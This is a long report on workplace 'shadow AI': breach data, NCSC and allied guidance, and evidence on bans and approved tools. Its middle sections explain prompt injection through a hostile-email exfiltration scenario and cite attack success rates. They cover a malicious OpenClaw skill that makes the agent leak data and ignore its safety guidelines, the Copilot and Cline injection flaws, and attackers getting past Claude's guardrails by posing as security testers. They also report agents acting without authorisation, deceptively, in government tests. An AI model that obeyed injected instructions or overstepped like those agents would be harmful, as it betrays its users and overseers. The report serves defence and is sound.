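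The shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise in 49% of cases and disrupted operations in 42%. More than one in five of the organisations affected paid a regulatory fine, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). In the 2025 edition of IBM's report, 32% of all breaches resulted in fines. Unless fines became much rarer in the following year, shadow AI incidents were less likely than other breaches to lead to one.

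UK breach costs fell slightly while the global average rose by 12%. Neither change is strong evidence about shadow AI, because many other things affect the cost of a breach.

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of AI-enabled attacks at $6 million. In these attacks, criminals used AI, for example to impersonate someone with a deepfake. The victim's staff may not have used any AI, so this figure does not measure the cost of unapproved AI tools at work.

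### Gartner's forecast

Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to IT executives, predicted in November 2025 that unauthorised ("shadow") AI would play a part in security or compliance incidents at over 40% of enterprises by 2030. Its announcement does not explain how Gartner arrived at 40% or how serious an incident has to be to count.

If a single breach of company policy counts as an incident, Gartner's 40% forecast had very probably come true before Gartner made it, because Netskope was already recording hundreds of data policy violations a month at its average customer. If Gartner meant incidents in which someone misused the data, there is far less evidence for the forecast, and 40% could be much too high. IBM's 43% does not resolve this, because IBM studied only organisations that had already been breached.

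The same announcement reports a survey of 302 cyber security leaders that Gartner conducted between March and May 2025. It found that 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public generative AI tools the organisation had prohibited. The 69% could therefore include organisations that had only a suspicion. Infosecurity Magazine left out the word "prohibited" when it reported the result, so its readers could have taken the figure to cover any use of public AI at work, including use that employers allowed.

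## Security tests and vulnerability reports on AI agents

The NCSC warns that an attacker who exploits an AI agent gains access to its data, services and privileges. This is close to true by definition, because whoever controls an agent that can read a mailbox can read the mailbox too. It is harder to say how easily attackers can take control of agents, and how often they do.

Attackers can exploit an ordinary software flaw, as with any program, or use prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agent will read.

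### One hostile email

Suppose the sales manager connects an unapproved assistant to the work mailbox and the company's shared drive. The manager clicks through a permission screen that lets the assistant read every email that arrives, open any file the manager can open and send messages in the manager's name. For a few weeks it summarises the inbox each morning and is very useful.

Then a stranger sends an email with instructions for the assistant to find certain documents on the shared drive and send them to an outside address. The assistant reads the email as part of its job. If it follows the instructions as though the manager had written them, it searches the drive and sends what it finds, perhaps before the manager has opened the email.

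The stranger had no right to open any file on that drive and didn't need the manager's password. The company's logs show the manager's account opening files that the manager is allowed to open, as they do every day. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), describes a similar problem in an imagined company whose purchasing agent has too much access. An attacker uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions.

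The manager's access normally limits the damage, but staff at many companies can open far more of the shared drive than they ever look at, and an assistant can search all of it quickly.

Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that an agent with read-only access can still leak data if it can see private information, read outside content and make outbound connections. The law firm Mishcon de Reya advises that an agent with a similar combination of capabilities should not work without human approval or another robust check.

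About 51% of respondents to BlackFog's survey connected AI tools to other systems without the IT department's approval, according to DigiWorld News' *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*. That figure could include people who linked a tool only to a calendar, so the share who have given an assistant access to their whole mailbox is probably much smaller.

### Why prompt injection may never be fully fixed

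The NCSC makes its fullest argument on this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post of 8 December 2025 by David C, one of its technical directors. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor to a carelessly built website can type text into a search box that the database runs as a command, sometimes exposing all the data it holds. The attack is nearly 30 years old, and developers can properly fix it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text as a command.

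A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers can label the email as data and train the model to give their own instructions priority. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they only influence the prediction, which a cleverly written email can also influence. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV that tells the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview.

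He concludes that there is "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection. His judgement is based on current models, which don't separate instructions from data, and somebody may yet design one that does. Filtering out suspicious phrases won't solve the problem, because an attacker can rephrase the same instruction in endless ways. He warns readers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

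David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a deputy is a program that uses its privileges on behalf of others. It becomes a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into misusing them. Developers can usually prevent this in ordinary software, for example by making the program check what the person asking is allowed to do. But a language model cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is following, so he thinks it will always be confusable. Developers should therefore assume that it will sometimes follow the wrong person, and limit what it can do when that happens.

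David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion: a model handling information from someone should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the sales manager's assistant would lose access to the shared drive while handling a stranger's email. That would defeat the attack, but it would also stop the assistant from looking up a price when a customer emails to request a quote.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich that David C recommends, describes a less drastic compromise. The system commits to a plan based on the user's request before it processes any outside text, and ordinary code enforces rules about where data can go. The protected system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. A hostile email could still trick the model into writing a false summary,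 but could not make it send the contracts to a stranger. An employee choosing an assistant has little chance of knowing whether the developer built it this way.

### How often the attacks work

Published defences have often done much worse against determined attackers than in their developers' own tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break 12 defences against prompt injection or attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

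Anthropic published unusually detailed prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a more tightly constrained coding test, no attack succeeded.

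If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be virtually certain to succeed within 200 attempts. The 78.6% figure therefore suggests that some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others. The contrast with the coding test also suggests that a model's vulnerability depends heavily on its task, so no single rate describes it. Anthropic sells the model, but these numbers are unflattering. It has since released several newer models, which may well be harder to attack.

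A criminal would struggle to make 200 attempts on one mailbox without anyone noticing, but could easily send one email to many people. If the attack worked 1% of the time and 1,000 recipients had connected an assistant to their mailbox, the criminal would gain control of about ten assistants.

Much less is known about attacks outside the laboratory. In a survey by Darktrace (2026), which sells security software, 32% of organisations reported a prompt injection attack, compared with nearly 62% that reported an attack involving a deepfake. Organisations could report attacks that failed, so the 32% is not a success rate. It also excludes attacks that nobody noticed, which may be the more successful ones.

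### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that many people installed on their own computers in early 2026, when it was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Users send it requests through WhatsApp or iMessage, and it can manage their email and calendar, control a web browser, read and write files, and run commands on the computer. Anyone can publish extensions for it, called skills.

People also used the agent at work. Token Security, which sells software for managing accounts and access, reported in January 2026 that 22% of its customers had at least one employee using it.

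Chang, Narajala and Habler, of the technology company Cisco, tested OpenClaw with a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which ranked first in the skill registry. Their scanner found nine security problems in the skill, two critical and five of high severity. The skill contained instructions for OpenClaw to secretly send data to a server controlled by the skill's author, and to ignore its safety guidelines so that it would act without asking first. The researchers called the skill "functionally malware" and said OpenClaw had failed "decisively".

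Someone had manipulated the ranking to make the skill look popular. This was apparently Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who built the skill as a harmless demonstration and pushed it to the top to show that this was possible. Cisco's test shows that OpenClaw would obey a malicious skill, and the manipulated ranking shows that users could not rely on popularity to avoid one, but neither shows how common such skills were. Chang and colleagues also cite research in which 26% of 31,000 agent skills had at least one vulnerability, but those skills were not all for OpenClaw, and a vulnerability is often an honest developer's mistake.

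Koi Security provided a better estimate in February 2026, when it checked all 2,857 skills then in OpenClaw's registry and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. The share of users who installed a malicious skill could have been much lower than 12% if most people stuck to a few well-known skills.

Many articles about OpenClaw cite a figure of 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical, and often credit it to the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky seems only to have reported the figure, which came from an audit in late January 2026, when the agent was still called Clawdbot. Large counts like this usually come from software that scans code and flags many weaknesses that no attacker could use, so the eight critical findings are more informative than the total. Neither number is much help in judging the version people are using in December.

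A flaw in OpenClaw is the clearest support for the NCSC's warning about vulnerable agents. Until OpenClaw's developers fixed it at the end of January, an attacker could take control of the agent if its user opened a malicious link, and could then run commands on the user's computer. An employer that did not know OpenClaw was on its computers depended on the employees who had installed it to read its security notices.

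Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings. It published the test to announce its skill scanner and later released DefenseClaw, a free tool for governing OpenClaw that works alongside Cisco's paid security products. But according to OpenClaw's own documentation, no setup is "perfectly secure", and Trend Micro, which compared OpenClaw with other agentic assistants, described the risks as inherent.

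### The advice of May and August 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out on 1 May 2026. The NCSC wrote it with the Australian agency and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The guidance says that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests that organisations consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process before handing it to an agent.

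Taken literally, this would rule out connecting even an approved assistant to most work mailboxes, because most contain something sensitive. Yet in Microsoft research reported in TechRadar's *Shadow AI 'double agents' are outpacing security visibility*, 62% of UK businesses were already deploying agents by early 2026, and 84% of business leaders considered unauthorised or poorly governed agents a serious security concern. Microsoft sells both agents and tools for governing them.

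The NCSC summarised the joint guidance in a blog post, which New Business reprinted and Infosecurity Magazine covered in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In the post, the NCSC says that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. An agent that the employer does not know about fails this test automatically. The NCSC also wants organisations to decide, before anyone connects an agent to real data, who owns it, who approves its access and who can stop it.

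A security specialist quoted by Information Security Buzz complained that the NCSC had listed "legacy" practices instead of ones specific to agents, such as treating a model's output with the same suspicion as text typed by a stranger. That practice would be a useful addition, but if David C is right that developers cannot make the model itself reliable, conventional limits on access are among the best protections available.

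On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice on agents, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The immediate reason was a series of incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Some involved "human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet", the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said, as UK Defence Journal reported. In July, researchers conducting a government-backed safety assessment found 19 instances across 10 test runs of agents taking action involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The most serious was a failed attack on an open-source software project.

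In these incidents, unlike in the hostile email case, the agents overstepped without an outsider hijacking them. The same precautions help in both cases, because limits on what an agent can access apply whatever the reason for its behaviour.

The August advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, rather than for someone connecting an assistant to an inbox. It begins with how much autonomy the agent needs. A person can approve each action beforehand, watch and step in when necessary, or leave the agent to run alone. The NCSC also advises against relying on a model's built-in safeguards, because attackers may bypass them.

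Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes the other measures in detail. The agent should run in a sandbox, a contained environment that controls which files and networks it can reach. Everything it can reach, including passwords and logged-in accounts, makes up its "blast radius", the area that a failure could damage. For network access, the NCSC sets out four levels:

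- At level 1, the agent can connect to anything on the internet.
- At level 2, it can connect only to destinations on an approved list.
- At level 3, it can connect only to the service that runs its AI model.
- At level 4, it has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

An employer that had followed this advice with an approved assistant would have been much better protected against the stranger's email, though some safeguards would have helped more than others.

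| Safeguard | Effect on the hostile email |
|---|---|
| A person approves each outgoing message | Stops the attack if the manager reads the request before clicking "approve" |
| Network access at level 2 | Stops uploads to unknown websites, but not messages sent through the company's own email system |
| The agent has its own account with minimal permissions | Limits the attacker to the few folders the agent needs |
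| Short-lived passwords and keys | Make stolen credentials useless sooner, but do nothing about files already sent |
| Logs of the agent's activity | Show that the agent opened the files and not the manager |
| An emergency stop | Prevents further losses once somebody notices |

Human approval is the most direct protection here, but it could easily become less effective with repetition. A manager who approves 50 harmless messages a day will probably not read the next one closely. Minimal permissions do not depend on anyone's attention, but someone has to set them up in advance and resist giving the agent access to another folder each time it fails to find something.

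Heaton writes that level 2 "closes the leak route" for agents that mostly read. That claim is too strong if the approved list includes a service where anyone can open an account, such as a file-sharing site, because the attacker may have an account there too.

### Whose agents have the looser guardrails?

The NCSC also said attackers were highly likely to use agents with looser guardrails to exploit weaknesses in corporate IT. It did not make clear whether it meant employees' agents or the attackers' own.

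The context suggests that the sentence refers to employees' agents. Both ITPro and Infosecurity Magazine report it immediately after the warning about attackers gaining an agent's privileges. Infosecurity Magazine also places the weaknesses "elsewhere in corporate IT", and "elsewhere" makes most sense if the attacker already controls something inside the company. On this reading, guardrails matter because a hijacked agent might probe the company's network if they are loose but refuse if they are strict. The August advice says that agents can find and exploit flaws in the controls around them, which would make a hijacked one useful to an intruder.

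But "use" is an odd word for hijacking, and the NCSC's other recent statements are often about attackers' own agents. In September 2026 David Chismon warned defenders against trying to copy "attackers' use of agentic tooling", ITPro reported. In November he and two colleagues published the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on defending against attacks created with "agentic offensive frameworks". The agency also forecast in 2025 that criminals would bypass models' safeguards and sell the results as a service, according to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. The NCSC still seems more likely to mean employees' agents, but its wording is ambiguous.

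The evidence is much stronger for attackers' own agents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, its name for a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes how the AI mapped the targets' systems, exploited vulnerabilities and moved through their networks. The attackers got past Claude's guardrails by pretending to do legitimate security testing. The NCSC said in July 2026 that AI had cut some of attackers' work from weeks to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*.

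If the NCSC meant attackers' own agents, its prediction had therefore largely come true before it published the post. Fixing known flaws quickly protects against these attacks better than removing unapproved tools does, since the NCSC judged in 2025 that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting such flaws.

Less evidence supports the prediction about employees' agents. The 2025 assessment's warning about AI connected to company systems, which Jones also reported, was also a forecast. The attacker in the Vercel break-in used stolen tokens and, as far as anyone has reported, did not direct the agent. In undated advice on unauthorised agents, Google Cloud wrote that the threat had "yet to materialize" and illustrated it with hypothetical cases.

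The NCSC's latest annual report does not settle how often hijacked AI agents cause incidents either. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Hijacked agents are not on that list, so they are unlikely to be a leading separately recorded cause. But an investigator could easily record a hijacked assistant as misuse of a valid account, or as phishing if the attack began with an email.

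### Approved agents have the same flaws

One objection is that approving an agent does not make it harder to confuse. Many companies have approved Microsoft 365 Copilot, and in June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it that let an attacker extract company data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. This is very close to what happened to the sales manager, but with an assistant that the IT department had bought.

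Approved software can also install an unapproved agent. In early 2026 an attacker planted an instruction in a public bug report for Cline, an AI coding tool, and combined it with several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update (Krebs on Security, 2026). The update installed the OpenClaw agent on developers' computers, so a company could have ended up with it even after carefully assessing and approving Cline.

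Approved tools can have security flaws too, but an employer can more easily investigate an attack on a tool it has approved. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers before the disclosure, so customers did not have to do anything, and it said no customer had been affected. Many providers of unapproved tools would also fix such a flaw themselves. But if an attack had succeeded, a company using Copilot would have known which staff had access and which logs to check. With an unapproved assistant, the company might not learn that it had anything to investigate.

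Approving an agent lets the employer limit its access and monitor it, but the employer still has to do both. Cunningham (2026), of Darktrace, argues that after approving agents, employers still need to understand how they behave in use. Darktrace sells software for monitoring that behaviour, but the point is sound, because an agent approved to summarise meetings may be reading contracts a few months later.

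An approved agent can be more dangerous than an unapproved one. The sales manager's assistant can access only what the manager can, while the purchasing agent in the joint guidance had access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company had given it broad permissions to save trouble and checked them only once, when it deployed the agent.

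## What is known about reducing unapproved use

The NCSC's advice on reducing shadow AI closely follows its July 2023 guidance on shadow IT. In both, the NCSC reasons that staff work around official tools that don't meet their needs, that blaming them discourages their colleagues from speaking up, and that quick approvals and good alternatives make the practice visible again. Researchers have good evidence that people work around inadequate tools. They have much weaker evidence that an approved alternative reduces unapproved AI use, and nobody seems to know by how much.

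### The 2023 guidance

In 2023 the NCSC listed some ordinary causes of shadow IT, such as running out of storage space, having no way to share data with an outside partner, or waiting too long for an answer from the IT department. It treated a workaround as a sign that the employer's policies need refining, and asked employers to take a "positive and no-blame approach". Its organisational measures were:

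- Avoid unnecessary restrictions, such as a ban on sharing files with outsiders through cloud storage.
- Set up a simple process for requesting tools, and answer requests promptly.
- Give people quick, controlled access to services outside the normal range, and tighten the controls later if necessary.
- Bring unofficial services under control, for example by moving their data to a supported platform.
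- Build a culture in which staff can say that a policy is stopping them from working.

The agency also listed technical measures, which *UK's NCSC Publishes New Shadow IT Guidance* (Pernet, 2023) describes in more detail. Most of them detect unknown devices, so they are not much use when someone opens a chatbot on a company-issued laptop.

| Measure | What it does | Use against a chatbot in a browser |
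|---|---|---|
| Network access controls | Decide which devices can join the network | Very little, since the laptop is allowed |
| Asset management | Records devices, software versions and owners | Little, though it may reveal AI programs that staff have installed |
| Network scanners | Search the network for unknown devices | Very little |
| Cloud access security broker (CASB) | Finds the cloud services staff use by monitoring traffic | Considerable, on traffic it can see |
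| Unified endpoint management | Manages all the company's devices from one dashboard | Some, if it controls what staff can install |

Simon B, introducing the guidance, wrote that technical controls are "only part of the solution".

### Workarounds and blame

The best-known research on this predates ChatGPT. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 in-depth interviews with employees of a large multinational company. They found that some employees who cared about security made up their own rule when they thought they couldn't follow the official one and still do their job, usually without the security department knowing. A sales manager who deletes customers' names before pasting a list into a chatbot is practising shadow security in this sense. Earlier researchers had mostly treated compliance as a yes-or-no matter.

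The researchers concluded that companies should learn from these home-made rules instead of trying to eliminate them. Interviews are a good way to find out why people break rules, and this part of the NCSC's reasoning is well supported. But the study covered only one company and did not test whether a more forgiving employer has fewer workarounds.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) summarises later research on shadow IT. A review of 107 studies concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT they have. Another study followed 27 unofficial systems after they were discovered. Some were phased out or replaced, while others were kept and managed by the IT department or the business unit that used them. An employer can choose between those outcomes only after it has found the system, which supports the NCSC's emphasis on getting people to talk.

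The evidence on whether strict rules and punishment reduce unapproved use consists largely of managers' opinions. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian water, energy and communications organisations. Several worried that heavy-handed rules would push staff onto personal devices. The chief information officer of the software company PagerDuty told IT Brew, in *Shadow AI still a problem*, that punishment had not worked as well as education. Mondaq also warns that punishment leads staff to hide their use. These views may all be right, but none of the sources compares employers that punish staff with employers that don't.

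Fear of punishment is also only one reason people hide their AI use. In a survey for the software company Zapier, 43% of people who used personal AI accounts for work wanted to keep their AI use private from their employer, according to Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI*. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) suggests that some senior staff may avoid approved tools because they do not want a record of how much they rely on AI. An amnesty does not help people who hide their AI use because they are afraid of looking less clever.

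A no-blame policy would change little at the many companies that don't object to unapproved AI use. In the US survey in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, only 10% of employees said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, while 16% said their company actively encouraged it. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* reports that 21% of employees in BlackFog's November 2025 survey thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as they finished the work on time.

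There is some evidence that training helps, but it is weak. Among Zapier's respondents who felt fully confident about what they could share with AI, 82% had received formal training, compared with 46% of those who were not very sure. Training may have made them confident, or confident people may work for employers that train their staff. Confident staff may also be wrong about what they can share. ITPro's *UK firms left in the dark over what workers are sharing* reported on a survey by SailPoint, which sells software for managing access. In that survey, 82% of respondents had invested in extra staff and skills training, but 67% of organisations could not account for what staff shared with AI.

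### Bans

The figure people most often quote against bans comes from Software AG, a German business process software company. Abdullahi (2024) reported that 46% of knowledge workers would keep using personal AI tools even if their organisation banned them completely. The September 2024 survey covered 6,000 people who work mainly at a desk or computer, split equally between the UK, the US and Germany.

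It is unclear whom the 46% describes. Software AG's *Chasing Shadows* (2024) reports that half of those who use AI tools their employer did not issue would defy a ban. Users of such tools were only a little over half of the 75% who used AI. On this reading, about 17% of all knowledge workers would defy a ban (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.46).

People's stated intentions are weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban. Most of these respondents were probably answering about a hypothetical ban. Defiance in an anonymous survey has no consequences, and someone who says they would carry on might change their mind if their employer contacted them about it. Answers also seem to depend on how the question is worded. Help Net Security reported a survey by TrustedTech, which resells Microsoft software, in which nearly a third of employees said they would continue despite a ban and possible disciplinary action.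 The two surveys had different samples, so the difference between their results does not show how much the threat of discipline matters.

People's reports of what they have already done are more useful. Zapier surveyed 1,005 US workers in May 2026, all at companies with at least 500 employees that already paid for AI tools. Boston 25 News reports that 26% said their organisation blocked or restricted certain tools and that they had used a personal device or account to reach them anyway. That 26% is of all respondents, including those whose employers blocked nothing. If half of all respondents had faced a block, about half of that group would have gone around it.

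*Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a much higher figure from PagerDuty's survey, in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. This is hard to reconcile with the 10% in the Journal of Accountancy's survey who said shadow AI was strictly prohibited. Perhaps many of PagerDuty's respondents counted any unapproved tool as banned, or their employers allowed some AI tools and banned others.

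Vanta, which sells compliance software, has records from more than 15,000 businesses. Employees at its average customer reinstalled revoked tools more than 100 times in 30 days, according to KESQ's *Workers are quietly using unapproved AI tools at work* (2026). Tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor came back most often. KESQ does not give the average customer's size, so the rate per employee is unclear. At a company with 2,000 staff, 100 reinstallations would be one for every 20 people. The figure is also better evidence about revoking access than about blocking it, because employees may be able to reconnect a revoked tool with a few clicks.

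The best before-and-after data on a ban comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. It used other countries' data to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban.

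Searches for VPNs rose after the ban, in a pattern the researchers thought was consistent with people looking for a way back to ChatGPT and soon finding one. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose significantly on the first working day and stayed high, while use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) further describes the data, which ends on 7 April, after one working week.

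So some Italians got around the ban quickly, but the study does not show what share of ChatGPT's users did so or gave up. It also does not cover employers' bans. These are probably easier to evade, because an office worker needs only a phone, not a VPN, but an employee who ignores one risks losing their job.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that only one of the 27 Australian organisations reported no shadow AI. It had blocked unapproved AI tools early in ChatGPT's rise, which makes it the most encouraging case for bans. Early blocking could plausibly work better than late blocking, because staff have not yet come to rely on the tools in their daily work. But the organisation reported only that it had not observed any shadow AI, and when a company blocks chatbots on its own network, any remaining use is on devices it can't observe.

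*The Shadow AI Catch-22*, by the consultancy DNV, states that bans "have not stopped adoption", citing an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought an official AI subscription while workers at over 90% regularly used personal tools. These figures do not show that bans fail, because a company without a subscription has not necessarily banned personal tools. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition barely changes risk, but the model's result depends on its assumptions about how people behave, which is the point in dispute.

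Bans probably reduce AI use on work computers. A sizeable minority of employees will get around them, and the employer will then know less about what those employees are doing.

### Approved alternatives

No published study appears to have measured unapproved AI use at the same organisations before and after they introduced an approved tool. This is surprising, because many companies sell such tools and some of them could easily run the study.

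The indirect evidence is mixed. Netskope's records show that the share of AI users on personal accounts fell as business accounts spread, as one would expect if the advice works. Many of the Australian organisations had supplied an approved tool, most commonly Microsoft Copilot, and thought it had reduced their risk. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that staff still used unapproved tools, particularly where they thought the approved one lacked features or was hard to get. One interviewee blamed the timing: "By the time we put those policies in place, people were already using ChatGPT".

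Harmonic Security analysed about 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions in a study published in May 2026. *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that work took up 64.5% of the time on personal accounts. Conversely, 45.6% of personal activity took place on employer-paid business plans. Staff seem to use whichever tool is already open. Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* adds that free and guest accounts made up only 15.5%, so many staff apparently pay for their own subscriptions and may be especially reluctant to switch. Harmonic sells software that monitors AI use. Its figures do not show what the same people did before their employers bought AI tools.

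A survey of American healthcare provides only weak evidence that AI governance reduces unapproved use. Black Book's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* reported that front-line staff in organisations with mature AI governance were 30% less likely to use generic AI tools every week. But the survey included only 136 front-line staff, 39% of whom used such tools weekly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*. If, for example, half of the 136 worked where governance was mature, and 32% of them used the tools weekly against 45% of the others, the gap would be 13 percentage points with a margin of error of about 16, so it could easily be due to chance. The generic tools also included Copilot, which some of these hospitals may have approved.

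Some organisations have studied the uptake of their own chatbots. An American children's hospital launched one in November 2023 that could safely handle patients' health information, and *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes how employees used it. However, a hospital's records of conversations with its own chatbot don't show whether anyone has stopped using ChatGPT.

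A large employer could test fairly cheaply whether providing an approved tool reduces unapproved use. It could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its departments, wait three months before giving it to the rest, and compare visits to personal AI accounts in the two halves. An anonymous survey in each half would help detect people who had just switched to using those accounts on their phones.

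### Leaks through approved tools

Sapio Research surveyed 400 IT security decision-makers for BlackFog in September 2026, half in the UK and half in the US, all at companies with more than 500 employees. Of these, 47% (about 188) said sensitive data at their organisation had been exposed through an AI tool, and 77% of that group (about 145) said an approved tool was involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure*.

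This means that providing approved tools is not enough on its own. A business contract changes what the provider can do with a customer list, but it does not stop an employee from pasting the wrong list into the tool. However, the 77% figure does not show that approved tools are more dangerous than unapproved ones, because that depends on how much people use each kind.

The published results do not include how much each kind of tool was used, so they cannot show whether approved or unapproved tools are riskier per prompt. If each organisation had one exposure through one tool, 77% of exposures would have come from approved tools and 23% from unapproved ones. If approved tools handled 90% of all prompts, unapproved tools would then have about 2.7 times as many exposures per prompt (23/10 compared with 77/90). If each kind handled half of the prompts, approved tools would have about 3.3 times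 as many. The rates would be equal if approved tools handled 77% of prompts.

The survey has other problems as a comparison. Infosecurity Magazine describes the 77% as a share of incidents, but LBC quotes BlackFog's chief executive, Darren Williams, calling it a share of organisations. If it is a share of organisations, one with nine leaks through personal accounts and one through Copilot would count towards the 77%. Security teams can also see far more of the activity in tools they manage, so they will notice more of the leaks there. And "approved tool" may not mean an approved account, since 34% of employees in BlackFog's earlier survey used free versions of tools their company had approved.

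LBC points out that the survey does not establish whether any of the data became public or whether hackers were involved. Employers would be right to conclude that approving a tool is not enough, although BlackFog benefits from that conclusion because it sells software that stops data leaving companies.

An approved assistant that searches company files can also show staff documents they have permission to open but were never meant to see. ShareGate's *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* (2026) reports that 29% of 850 IT and security leaders surveyed in March 2026 said AI tools had surfaced sensitive data they should not have accessed. Only 51% had reviewed permissions and other governance across the whole organisation since switching on Microsoft's AI tools. ShareGate sells software for such reviews, but an employer would be wise to carry one out before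 launching an assistant.

### What technical controls can catch

In the BlackFog survey, 35% of security leaders said their organisation had written rules about what staff must not enter into prompts but no technical means of enforcing them. The case for enforcement is that staff may forget a written rule when they are in a hurry. Matthias Haas is the chief technology officer of IGEL, which sells software for managing work computers. He argues in SC Media UK's *Shadow AI use creates security gaps, requiring technical enforcement* that policies work only when employers back them with visibility and controls at the point of access.

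If an employee opens ChatGPT on a work laptop, the company's cloud access security broker (CASB) might block it, show a warning, or allow the company's business account and refuse personal ones. The last option suits AI tools best, because blocking the whole website also blocks the company's approved account.

If the manager gets through, data loss prevention (DLP) software can still block a list that matches one of the company's rules, as ITPro's *The top four steps to eliminate shadow IT* explains. Four hundred email addresses in one paste are easy to detect, but a sentence like "our biggest customer in Leeds is about to leave us" is harder to catch and may be worth more to a competitor.

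Older DLP software has a more basic weakness. It monitors files and does not detect copying and pasting, LayerX co-founder Or Eshed writes in *AI Is Now the #1 Data Exfiltration Vector in the Enterprise*. LayerX's 2025 data suggests that this matters. According to The Hacker News' *AI Is Already the #1 Data Exfiltration Channel in the Enterprise* (2025), 77% of employees pasted data into AI tools, and 82% of the pasting was from accounts the employer did not manage. (The 77% must be a share of AI users, since only 45% of employees used AI tools at all.) Newer products, including the browser software that LayerX sells, can inspect pasted text, so Eshed's criticism applies more to the tools a company already has than to those it could buy.

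The security team also has to deal with the alerts. One of the Australian organisations had more than 1,300 in a month, or about 60 every working day. If most are trivial, the team will start to skim them.

AI agents are harder to detect than chatbots. Canale and Soulis explain that a network monitor can detect an encrypted connection to an AI provider, but not which program on the computer opened it. The connection often goes through a delivery service that thousands of unrelated websites share. If the AI model runs on the laptop itself, the monitor detects nothing. Agents are also hard to identify by their behaviour, because an ordinary program can also hold a connection open and run commands.

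A free detector for Windows combines several clues, including which AI service a program contacts and what its settings contain. Researchers tested it on one computer with 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs, some of which behaved exactly like agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simpler detection rules based on behaviour flagged all of these lookalikes. The new detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of its runs.

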